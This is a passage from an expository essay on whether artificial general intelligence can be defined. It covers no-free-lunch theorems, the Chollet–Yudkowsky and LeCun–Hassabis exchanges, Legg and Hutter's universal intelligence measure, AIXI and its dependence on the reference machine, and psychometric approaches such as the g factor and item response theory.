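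They disagree with Wolpert about who has to justify what. Wolpert argues that pointing out that the world is not uniform achieves nothing by itself. The table's last row supports him, because its weights are also unequal but favour the learner that reverses patterns. He adds that averaging over all possible distributions makes the algorithms tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average weights the distributions equally, and that Wolpert has given no reason for doing so. They also deny that equal weights are a neutral starting point, because treating all rules as equally likely means assuming that the past never tells us anything about the future. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as another blue one.

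Wolpert seems right that preferring one learner to another requires some assumption about the problems, and his critics seem right that this gives no reason to weight all problems equally. The theorems therefore leave open whether a broadly capable system can exist, but they rule out explaining its success by its design alone.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky, 2017

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote an essay arguing that AI systems would not improve themselves explosively. One of his premises was that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", for which he cited the no-free-lunch theorem. He also wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus, and he doubted that a newborn human brain could learn to run an octopus's body.

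Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, quoted and answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought citing it in a discussion of AI's limits was "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky's own argument compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. The narrowest method always gives heads a 73% chance. That is ideal for one particular coin and useless for learning about any other. A broader method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a chance of one in six. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule comes close to the right figure after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also adjust to a coin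 that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is broader still, because a person can notice that a coin is repeating "heads, tails, tails", whereas Laplace's rule would only settle on one third. At the top of the ladder Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the shorter programs. He calls it "utterly intractable".

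Laplace's rule loses little accuracy by being flexible. Over 1,000 flips, it gives the sequence that occurs at least 1/1,001 of the probability that a forecaster who knew the coin's bias would have given it. If the coin lands heads only 70 times, the fixed 73% forecast gives the sequence less than 1/10⁴⁰⁰ of the informed forecaster's probability.

The ladder is a good answer to the claim that all methods must be equally specialised, but it doesn't make generality independent of weights. On a coin with a 73% bias, the fixed forecast still beats Laplace's rule slightly. Laplace's rule comes out ahead overall when the weights cover a wide range of biases and are not concentrated near 73%. Most people would accept this condition, which is why the ranking seems obvious. Yudkowsky himself states this dependence when he says that some problems are more general than others "relative to the low-entropy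 universe we actually live in", by which he means a universe with regularities that can be described compactly.

Chollet wrote that a problem-solving algorithm "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". Yudkowsky replies that the human brain's problem is a class of problems that may be very broad. Neither describes generality as a property of the brain alone. They disagree about how wide the class is, which the theorem does not determine.

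Yudkowsky's evidence is that people can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them to live there. The Moon has enough in common with the Earth, including the same physics, for human learning to work there. He expects that people at a console could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aircraft. If so, humans would cover much of the octopus's range as well as their own. This is reasonable evidence of breadth, though it allows people to use machines and consoles. Humans would compare less favourably under a budget that excluded tools and on a family of sea-floor tasks.

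### LeCun and Hassabis, 2025

The same argument resurfaced in December 2025 in an exchange between two prominent AI researchers, which The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence made no sense as a concept, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot search enough moves or remember enough positions.

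Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He wrote that brains are extremely general. Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, he argued, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and Hassabis judge people by different standards. LeCun compares human play with the best play available, and by that standard people do poorly at a task they had always thought of as a test of intellect. Hassabis is impressed by how many kinds of things people have managed to do at all. Like Agüera y Arcas and Bach in the opening section, they could agree on all the facts and still reach different conclusions.

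Hassabis usefully distinguishes "general" from "universal". A universal system would do well on every possible problem, which the theorems rule out, while a general one only has to do well on a wide range of problems. But he also accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the target distribution it is learning. That is close to the relational view, since someone still has to specify the distribution.

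### Computing something and learning it

Hassabis also made an argument that seems to avoid this problem. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program that any computer can run. Hassabis wrote that, in theory, a general system of this kind "is capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. If this account were sound, it would define generality without a task distribution.

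But being able to run a program is different from being able to find it. An old home computer with an endless supply of disks could run any program, including one that plays perfect chess, if someone wrote the program and loaded it. Nobody would call the computer generally intelligent for that reason. If "learning" includes receiving the finished program as data, then the home computer can learn anything computable, just as a universal machine can.

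If learning means working out the pattern from examples, the claim is false even with unlimited time and memory. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a proof that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones and always gives an answer, one can build a sequence by running the program, writing down the opposite of its prediction, and repeating. The program is wrong at every step, however much data it gets. Yet the sequence is computable, and a second program can predict it perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers. So for every program that learns to predict, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Solomonoff induction avoids this result only because no computer can carry it out.

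Setting aside a sequence because it was designed to defeat one particular learner means deciding that some computable tasks don't count. Such a sequence may be a curiosity, but Hassabis's argument was appealing because it covered all computable tasks.

If computability is the only restriction, even ordinary tasks become impossible to learn with finite resources. Any rule on a finite set of inputs is computable, because a program can store a table of the answers. Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the table has no pattern, a learner that has seen a million entries can only guess at the remaining 48,576. With 300 features, the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. What can be learned in practice depends on which tables are likely and how many entries the learner may see.

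Current AI models may also not qualify as approximate Turing machines. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, spends a bounded amount of computation on each input. Even when it writes out its reasoning step by step, it is not a universal computer, because it can only take in a limited length of text. External memory could remove this limit in principle, but then the model and its memory would be universal only as a combined system, and any laptop is universal in the same sense.

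### How much a preference for simplicity helps

The more careful version of the orderly-world reply defines order. Lattimore and Hutter identify it with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a rule is simple if a short computer program can produce it. A very short program can print a million ones in a row, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably take about a million bits to describe. Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights in the learning theorem with a version of the universal distribution, which gives simple rules more weight.

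Under these weights some learner does better than chance. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses a crude one, which guesses 1 if every label it has seen is 1 and otherwise uses a fallback that does no worse than random guessing. The rule that labels everything 1 is so simple that it keeps at least a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, and this brings the expected error below a half. They call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

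They get a much better guarantee for a learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen. When there are many inputs and the learner sees a small random share θ of them, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2*K*/(*n*θ), where *n* is the number of inputs and *K* is the complexity of the true rule in bits. With a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a rule of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 2%, leaving aside some constants. For a rule with no pattern, *K* is about a million and the formula guarantees nothing.

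The labelled inputs must also be a broad sample. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner given only the first eight sees only zeros as labels. The simplest explanation is that every label is zero, which is wrong for the other eight inputs. So even in a very simple world, success depends on which cases the learner sees. No computer can run the method exactly, either, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, though compression software can approximate it.

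Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that favouring simplicity is a bias, but they call it universal because it favours no particular style of structured problem. Wolpert answers that they have chosen a distribution and shown that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. He is plainly right about this, but the theorems do not settle whether Lattimore and Hutter's distribution deserves a special status.

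Everitt and colleagues found that the same preference for simplicity helps much less with search. A free lunch exists, but even the best method needs a number of trials that grows in proportion to the number of options. This is because some problems are easy to describe but hard to solve, such as finding a needle in a haystack. With a million options, describing the needle's position takes only about 20 bits, but any method needs about 500,000 trials on average to find it if all positions are equally likely. Weighting problems by simplicity always leaves at least a fixed fraction of the total weight on problems like this. That fraction may be tiny, and Everitt and colleagues warn against being "too gloomy" about a mostly theoretical result. But the result shows that a world can be simple and still be hard for a problem-solver, so "orderly" has to mean something more specific than "has a short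 description".

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the relevant kind of order in real data by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on many subjects. Most of the labels compressed far more than random labels could. The researchers then turned each column of tables about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into a pixel, and gave the results to networks designed for images. The networks still predicted well, although these images had none of the spatial structure that the networks were designed to use. The researchers also used the simplicity of the trained networks to calculate an upper limit on their error. This limit was close to the actual error, which suggests that a preference for simple solutions explains most of the networks' success.

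They found a similar preference in language models. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Larger versions had a stronger preference for simple sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, in which each term is *i* × (*i* + 2). Untrained GPT-2 models with random settings also favoured repetitive sequences, so the preference does not come entirely from human text.

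*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows how the performance of the same kind of network depends on the distribution of tasks. The tasks are yes/no functions of seven yes/no inputs. Averaged over all such functions, the network's error on unseen inputs is 50%, as the theorem requires. The network does better than chance on the simpler functions.

Goldblum and colleagues also answer the practical worry that different problems need different specialised models. A single system could contain many such models and test which one suits the problem. By their calculation, if someone picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the chosen model's error on new examples from the same source would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test.

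This is good evidence that one kind of learner can cope with many of the problems people care about. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people collected the datasets in the hope of learning something from them. Breaking a modern cipher is also a real task, and although a short program produces the coded messages, nobody knows a practical way to learn to read them from examples. The same learner would score much worse on an evaluation that included many such tasks.

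### An orderly world allows many distributions

The world has structure, which rules out the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems, so the theorems don't show that no system can be broadly capable. But many other weightings are compatible with that structure. Coding, writing and physical planning, the three tasks from the opening example, all have plenty of structure, but that is no reason to give physical planning 10% of the weight rather than 60%. We therefore can't determine from structure alone whether system X or system Y is more general.

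Part of the confusion is that the word "distribution" is used for two things. One is how likely each possible answer is within a task, and the order in the world is a reason to expect patterns there to continue. The other is μ, the weight given to each task. Physics might explain why a robot that has lifted a thousand boxes can lift the next one, but it has no bearing on how much lifting boxes matters compared with writing software.

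Estimating μ by counting how often each task comes up in the world would give different results depending on whose tasks were included. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are sceptical of the idea that the universe has an objective distribution of learning problems, and they find it highly implausible that machine learning relies on any general assumption about how learnable the world is. In their view, each application needs only its own local assumptions, which the user supplies by choosing a model, meaning a set of candidate rules or a prior over them. They argue that a method can then be sound relative to any model it is given. With enough data and a set of candidates that isn't too complex, choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data gives a rule that performs nearly as well as the best in the set, while choosing the one with the most errors gives a rule that performs nearly as badly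 as the worst.

This is a persuasive account of how a statistician works, but it is harder to apply to an AGI, which people usually expect to handle a new problem without an expert choosing the model. If the system chooses its own model, then its method and its way of choosing models together form a learner that works from data alone, and that learner must have its own bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a method combined with a fixed model is biased in this way, and they note that the method and the model are hard to separate in deep learning.

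An orderly world therefore gives us a class of plausible distributions, which is enough for some comparisons without further choices. Laplace's rule is more general than a fixed 73% forecast across almost any range of coins someone might care about. For systems with uneven abilities, like X, the class is too wide to yield a single answer. To narrow it, we must either decide which tasks matter or find a reason to treat one weighting, such as the one that favours short programs, as correct.

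## Weighting every computable environment by its simplicity

The best-known attempt to single out one weighting as correct comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate.

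### The formula

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. For example, in one game the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Because the environment supplies the reward, each environment is a complete task, including the scoring.

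The score of an agent *A*, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(*A*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) × *V*(ν, *A*),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν. *V*(ν, *A*) is the total reward that *A* can expect to collect in ν. *K*(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

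This settles most of the choices from the opening section. The task family is all computable environments, the weights are 2^(−*K*), and the scoring rule is expected reward. There is no resource budget, because Legg and Hutter don't think efficiency is part of intelligence. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. There is no pass mark either, so Υ ranks agents but doesn't determine which of them are general.

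The scoring rule also depends on how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to set this preference by hand, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, and the weights on the environments determine how much patience raises an agent's score.

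Any single task that people care about has almost no weight. If a program for the rules of chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, the weight of chess would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Deep Blue therefore scores very low. A simple agent that records which action led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit regularities in many of the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter regard this as the right result for a narrow machine. They are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high. Υ is therefore poorly suited to settling the disputes in the opening section, because a system could become much better at coding, writing and physical planning while its score barely changed.

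### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test, and Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight so that their measure rewards this kind of reasoning on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

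*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) objects more specifically that shorter programs are better when a learner is looking for one that explains its data, but Υ uses programs to test the agent. Since longer programs tend to pose harder tests, they arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that, with infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

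Like the order in the world, Occam's razor leaves open how much coding counts relative to physical planning. Suppose an agent can tell the two kinds of environment apart from its first observation. If an evaluator multiplied the weight of every coding environment by 100, the best way to act in each kind of environment would stay the same, and so would the best possible agent. But the change could reverse the ranking of X and Y, which are both imperfect.

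### AIXI and the limits of computation

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted it well. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores without being separately instructed to, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever it expects the knowledge to lead to more reward later.

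AIXI gets the highest score almost by construction, since its starting beliefs match the weights in the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, points out that AIXI earns the highest weighted average reward but not the highest reward in every environment. On a particular set of benchmarks, a more specialised system such as a large neural network might score higher.

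No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. A longer search can lower the estimate of *K*, but no general method can confirm that the estimate has reached the true value. A practical test would have to sample a finite number of environments and replace *K* with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building such a test is "not straightforward".

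Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that a computer could exploit. This concept is precise, even though no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random. The reply is good, and it means Υ could have a definite value even if nobody can find out what it is. But the comparison also exposes a weakness in Υ. The ranking of agents by Υ depends on which universal computer the definition uses, while the randomness of a sequence in this sense does not.

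### One bit on one computer, ten on another

The length of a program depends on the language, so *K* is relative to a chosen universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs using an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates them. Switching computers therefore changes the complexity of every environment by at most the length of an interpreter. Because of this result, called the invariance theorem, theorists often treat the choice of computer as a detail.

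Suppose on computer P the shortest program for a coding environment is 1 bit long and the shortest program for a physical planning environment is 10 bits long, while on computer Q the lengths are reversed. The weight of coding is 1/2 on P and 1/1,024 on Q, or 512 times smaller. As in the opening section, system X scores 0.9 on coding and 0.2 on physical planning, and system Y scores 0.6 on both.

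| | Computer P | Computer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of coding | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Weight of physical planning | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| X's score from the two | 0.450 | 0.101 |
| Y's score from the two | 0.301 | 0.301 |

If X and Y do equally well everywhere else, X is more intelligent on P and Y is more intelligent on Q. The invariance theorem allows this, since no complexity has changed by more than nine bits.

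The theorem is more useful for prediction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the rule's complexity. Nine extra bits raise that limit by a fixed amount, which matters less as the number of predictions grows. Υ has no similar correction, because the weights stay fixed once the evaluator has set them. The theorem guarantees only that a score on one computer is at least 1/512 of the score on the other. For an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the fraction would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is too small to be a useful bound on scores between 0 and 1.

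Even for prediction, the guarantee weakens when the predictor is approximate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one reference computer's distribution and tested on another's. If *c* is the largest difference in complexity between the two computers and η measures how far the trained predictor falls short of the ideal one, the extra error is at most on the order of *c* + 4^*c* × η. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. But for *c* = 9, η is already multiplied by 262,144, so the predictor would have to be extremely close to ideal for the limit to be useful.

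Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machines were simple.

### What a badly chosen computer can do

Hibbard shows how large the effect can be without such a restriction. He modifies an ordinary universal computer so that the one-digit program "1" produces a chosen environment. Every other useful program must begin with ten zeros, followed by a program for the original computer. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. An agent's score is therefore almost exactly half its result in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue is close to the most intelligent agent possible by this measure.

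A stricter definition of "universal" wouldn't exclude Hibbard's computer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loosest, a computer is universal if every output has some input that produces it. The second requires the computer to give every output at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other computer gives that output. The strongest requires it to imitate any other computer exactly after reading the right prefix. Hibbard's computer is universal even in this sense if the original was, because the prefix can include the ten zeros.

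In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend the problem from the measure to AIXI. They call their results "entirely negative", even though Hutter had helped create both the measure and AIXI.

The main construction in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" is the "dogmatic prior". It can be built around any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. The prior includes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With a suitable choice of reference computer, this environment gets a very high weight. AIXI then follows the policy because it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates. It never learns that this expectation is wrong, because while it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment. It deviates only if it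 expects almost no reward from continuing to follow the policy.

Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy it has to follow gets only every third digit right. AIXI will keep following this policy and do worse than someone tossing a coin, even though its learning method is best at prediction. This happens only if AIXI maximizes long-run reward, because the threat has no effect on an agent that maximizes only its next reward.

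Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about scores:

- An AIXI that uses a badly chosen computer can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible Υ, when the measure itself uses an ordinary computer.
- An ordinary AIXI can score close to zero if the measure uses a badly chosen computer. The evaluator gives nearly all the weight to an environment that pays 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever if it is anything else. With a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and some other agent scores at least 0.999.
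- Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the highest possible score under some choice of computer.

Leike and Hutter also prove that Pareto optimality can't rank agents without the weights, because every agent is Pareto optimal when the task family includes all computable environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, which doesn't depend on a reference computer. To see why every agent has it, suppose that agent B does better than agent A in some environment. At some point the two must respond differently to the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's response and 0 forever for any other, so B does worse than A there.

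This shows that a "universal" measure still depends on the choice of computer, although Legg and Hutter needed one that didn't. It doesn't show that an ordinary choice would make AIXI behave stupidly.

### Looking for a natural computer

The obvious reply is to allow only natural reference computers. Leike and Hutter call the computers in their own proofs unnatural, and most people would say the same of one that needs ten zeros in front of nearly every program. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's number of internal states and symbols. This would probably exclude the most contrived examples, but it would still leave many machines, and someone has to decide that states and symbols are the right things to count.

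In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this decision by ranking computers according to how easily they simulate one another. In his scheme, one computer is more likely to simulate another if the interpreter it needs is short. If this process settled into stable proportions, those would show which computers are most natural, but Leike and Hutter report that none exist.

Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen computer and some standard one. This moves the problem to the choice of the standard, and it may still allow dogmatic computers. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a dogmatic computer for which AIXI deviates from the dogma only when it expects a reward below 0.001 needs 10 extra bits to run an ordinary computer's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary computer, the dogma and the threshold, but a dogma such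 as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each researcher could still write in a preferred language and include the interpreter in the count. This would give Υ a definite value by convention. The choice of machine, however, affects more than the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer, but switching from computer P to computer Q changed which of X and Y was more intelligent.

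Accepting only the results that hold on every universal computer would leave Υ unable to rank any two agents that behave differently. If agents A and B respond differently to a situation both can reach, one environment can reward only A's response and another only B's. By Hibbard's construction, some universal computer puts half its weight on the environment that favours A, and another does the same for B, so neither agent ranks higher on every computer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only such results in a theory of what an observer should expect to see next. The approach has some plausibility there because the predictions from different computers never differ by more than a constant factor.

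Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This is a sensible way to build a useful system, but somebody has to decide which sources are interesting. Genewein and colleagues also say that they do not use Legg and Hutter's score literally, and they define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Almost twenty years after proposing a measure free of human standards, Legg and Hutter coauthored a definition that relies on such standards.

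Leike and Hutter find one standard that is neither trivial nor relative to a reference computer. It requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the best available from its current position shrink to zero on average over time. AIXI fails this standard, but a modified version that explores more can meet it. Like the worst-case criterion, the standard uses a family of tasks without weighting them. But it doesn't constrain how an agent performs in any finite period. An agent can also meet it after entering a trap from which nothing good is possible, because the best available reward is then low too. Leike and Hutter say that meeting the standard requires exploration the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

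### Putting the distribution into the definition

Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence lets the user choose the distributions over environments and goals, rather than treating one weighting as privileged. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* presents it as a slight generalisation of Legg and Hutter's measure, because the user can still choose weights based on program length.

In Υ, a goal's weight depends on how short a program can express its reward. A simulated kitchen that rewards an agent for switching the light on and off would count for far more than the same kitchen with a reward for cooking a good meal, because a good meal takes much more code to specify. Goertzel's version separates goals from environments, so someone who wants a cook can give cooking 90% of the weight in kitchens.

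*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* describes a method for estimating the measure by observing a real system in a real environment. Observation can supply some of the numbers, such as how often a household robot is in the kitchen or the garden, but the weights on goals are harder to observe. A log of requests records what the owners asked this robot to do, but not what they would ask of a better one or how much a child's requests should count. Someone also has to judge the "natural" timescale over which the definition measures each goal.

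### Weak hypotheses instead of short ones

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett sees the dependence on a reference computer as a sign that program length is the wrong thing to measure. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software alone depend on the interpreter. He proposes treating an agent as part of its environment and making objective claims about intelligence on that basis. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he adds that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form, whereas success on new cases depends on what the hypothesis permits.

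His alternative is to choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, meaning the one that rules out the least. The argument relies on counting, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a hypothesis permits three decisions beyond the cases already seen. It then fits 2³ = 8 ways of extending the task, one for each set of those decisions that could turn out to be correct. A weaker hypothesis that permits five such decisions fits 2⁵ = 32 extensions. If all extensions are equally likely, the weaker hypothesis is four times as likely to be right, however long either one is when written down.

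Bennett's argument that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a task distribution. Under a different distribution, an agent can succeed more often by choosing a stronger hypothesis, if the extensions that fit only that hypothesis come up often enough.

The count also requires a finite vocabulary, which specifies the distinctions that the agent can sense and act on. Suppose a finer vocabulary splits each of the first hypothesis's three decisions into two but leaves the other's five unchanged. The first hypothesis now fits 2⁶ = 64 extensions and becomes the weaker of the two. Bennett can answer that the vocabulary depends on the agent's body, so it is a physical fact and not a free choice. The body is a better basis than an arbitrary reference computer. But agents with different bodies have different vocabularies, so anyone comparing a warehouse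 robot with a language model still has to decide which distinctions count for both.

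## General ability as a trait that tasks only reveal

Psychologists who study human ability usually treat a person's test scores as evidence of a latent trait, such as the g factor, that doesn't depend on which tests they take. Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, and Bennett all start instead from a set of tasks and argue about how to weight those tasks.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed g, a general factor of intelligence, in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. Nearly all correlations between cognitive tests are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. A single factor, which is a weighted combination of test scores, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. The weights are chosen to capture as much of that variance as possible.

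Spearman also thought that the choice of tests hardly matters. Under his principle of the "indifference of the indicator", two tests that correlate equally strongly with g measure it equally well, whether they use words, numbers or shapes. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the g factors from independently built test batteries, and Krakauer reports that these factors correlated at more than 0.95. A follow-up in 2008 gave much the same result, except for one battery that contained only a few very similar puzzles. The batteries could therefore differ a good deal and still yield nearly the same g, as long as each contained varied tests.

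This is probably the best evidence that a general ability can be independent of the list of tasks. If two evaluators use different test batteries and get nearly the same ranking, they don't need to agree on how to weight the tasks. *Defining Intelligence* applies the idea to machines and describes AGI as a reflection of the shared variance in artificial systems' performance.

Taken literally, that description implies that a single system could not be an AGI on its own, because it has no variance to share. Shared variance also doesn't depend on how well the systems perform. If three systems score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on every task, one factor explains all the differences between them, although all three do badly on every task. At best, a strong common factor means that one scale can rank the systems, and somebody still has to decide where on that scale "general" begins.

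### Correlation without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. Many psychologists accept that the pattern exists but doubt that a single capacity causes it.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how test scores could correlate without a general ability. If people had 100 small skills that varied independently, and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 skills and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the main factor would account for about 55% of the variance, which is in the normal range for real people. Other psychologists suggest that separate abilities help each other grow during childhood, which would also make them correlate.

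If Thomson was right, a g score is close to an average over the skills that the tests happen to sample. Batteries that sample widely from the same pool of skills will produce similar g scores, as Johnson and colleagues found, but a battery from a different pool might produce different ones.

Defenders of g point out that it predicts job performance, education and health. These are good reasons to measure it, but an index can be useful without being a cause. A cost-of-living index, for example, predicts wage demands, but it still depends on a basket of goods that statisticians choose.

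### Separating the ability from the items

Item response theory is the standard way to estimate a latent trait from answers to particular questions, or "items". Its simplest version gives the probability of success as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the person or system (not a pass mark, as in the opening section) and b is the difficulty of the item. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

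A system with θ = 1 succeeds on 88% of items of difficulty −1 and on 12% of items of difficulty 3. Its average score can fall anywhere between these figures, depending on the mix of items, but its θ stays the same. A weaker system with θ = −1 succeeds on 50% of the easy items and 2% of the hard ones. The stronger system's odds of success are about 7.4 times the weaker system's on both the easy and the hard items. This ratio doesn't depend on the items, so changing the task distribution can't reverse the systems' ranking.

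This result holds only if one ability explains success on every item. Systems X and Y from the opening section do not meet this condition. X's odds of success are six times Y's on coding but one sixth of Y's on physical planning, and no pair of θ values can produce both ratios.

An evaluator could still fit the formula to the results of X and Y and get a θ for each. But when all test-takers answer the same items, this formula ranks them by their number of correct answers, so the number of items of each kind acts as that kind's task weight. X would have the higher estimated ability on a test with items in proportion to the first set of weights from the opening section, and Y would have the higher one on a test that used the second set.

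A good fit on the included items, such as coding and writing, is no evidence about items that were left out, such as physical planning. The numbers on the scale also have no meaning by themselves, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Defining "general" as θ above 2 therefore requires identifying some items of difficulty 2 and deciding that even odds of success on them are enough.

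### A score that belongs to a universe

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues took the opposite approach in generalizability theory, which they developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. They treated every score as a sample from a "universe" of observations that the evaluator would accept in its place. A universe might consist of all essays on a set range of topics, written on any day and marked by any trained teacher. The evaluator wants to know the universe score, which is the average a person would get over the whole universe. This score is undefined without a universe, so the theory is very close to the relational view, though it came several decades before anyone applied that view to AGI.

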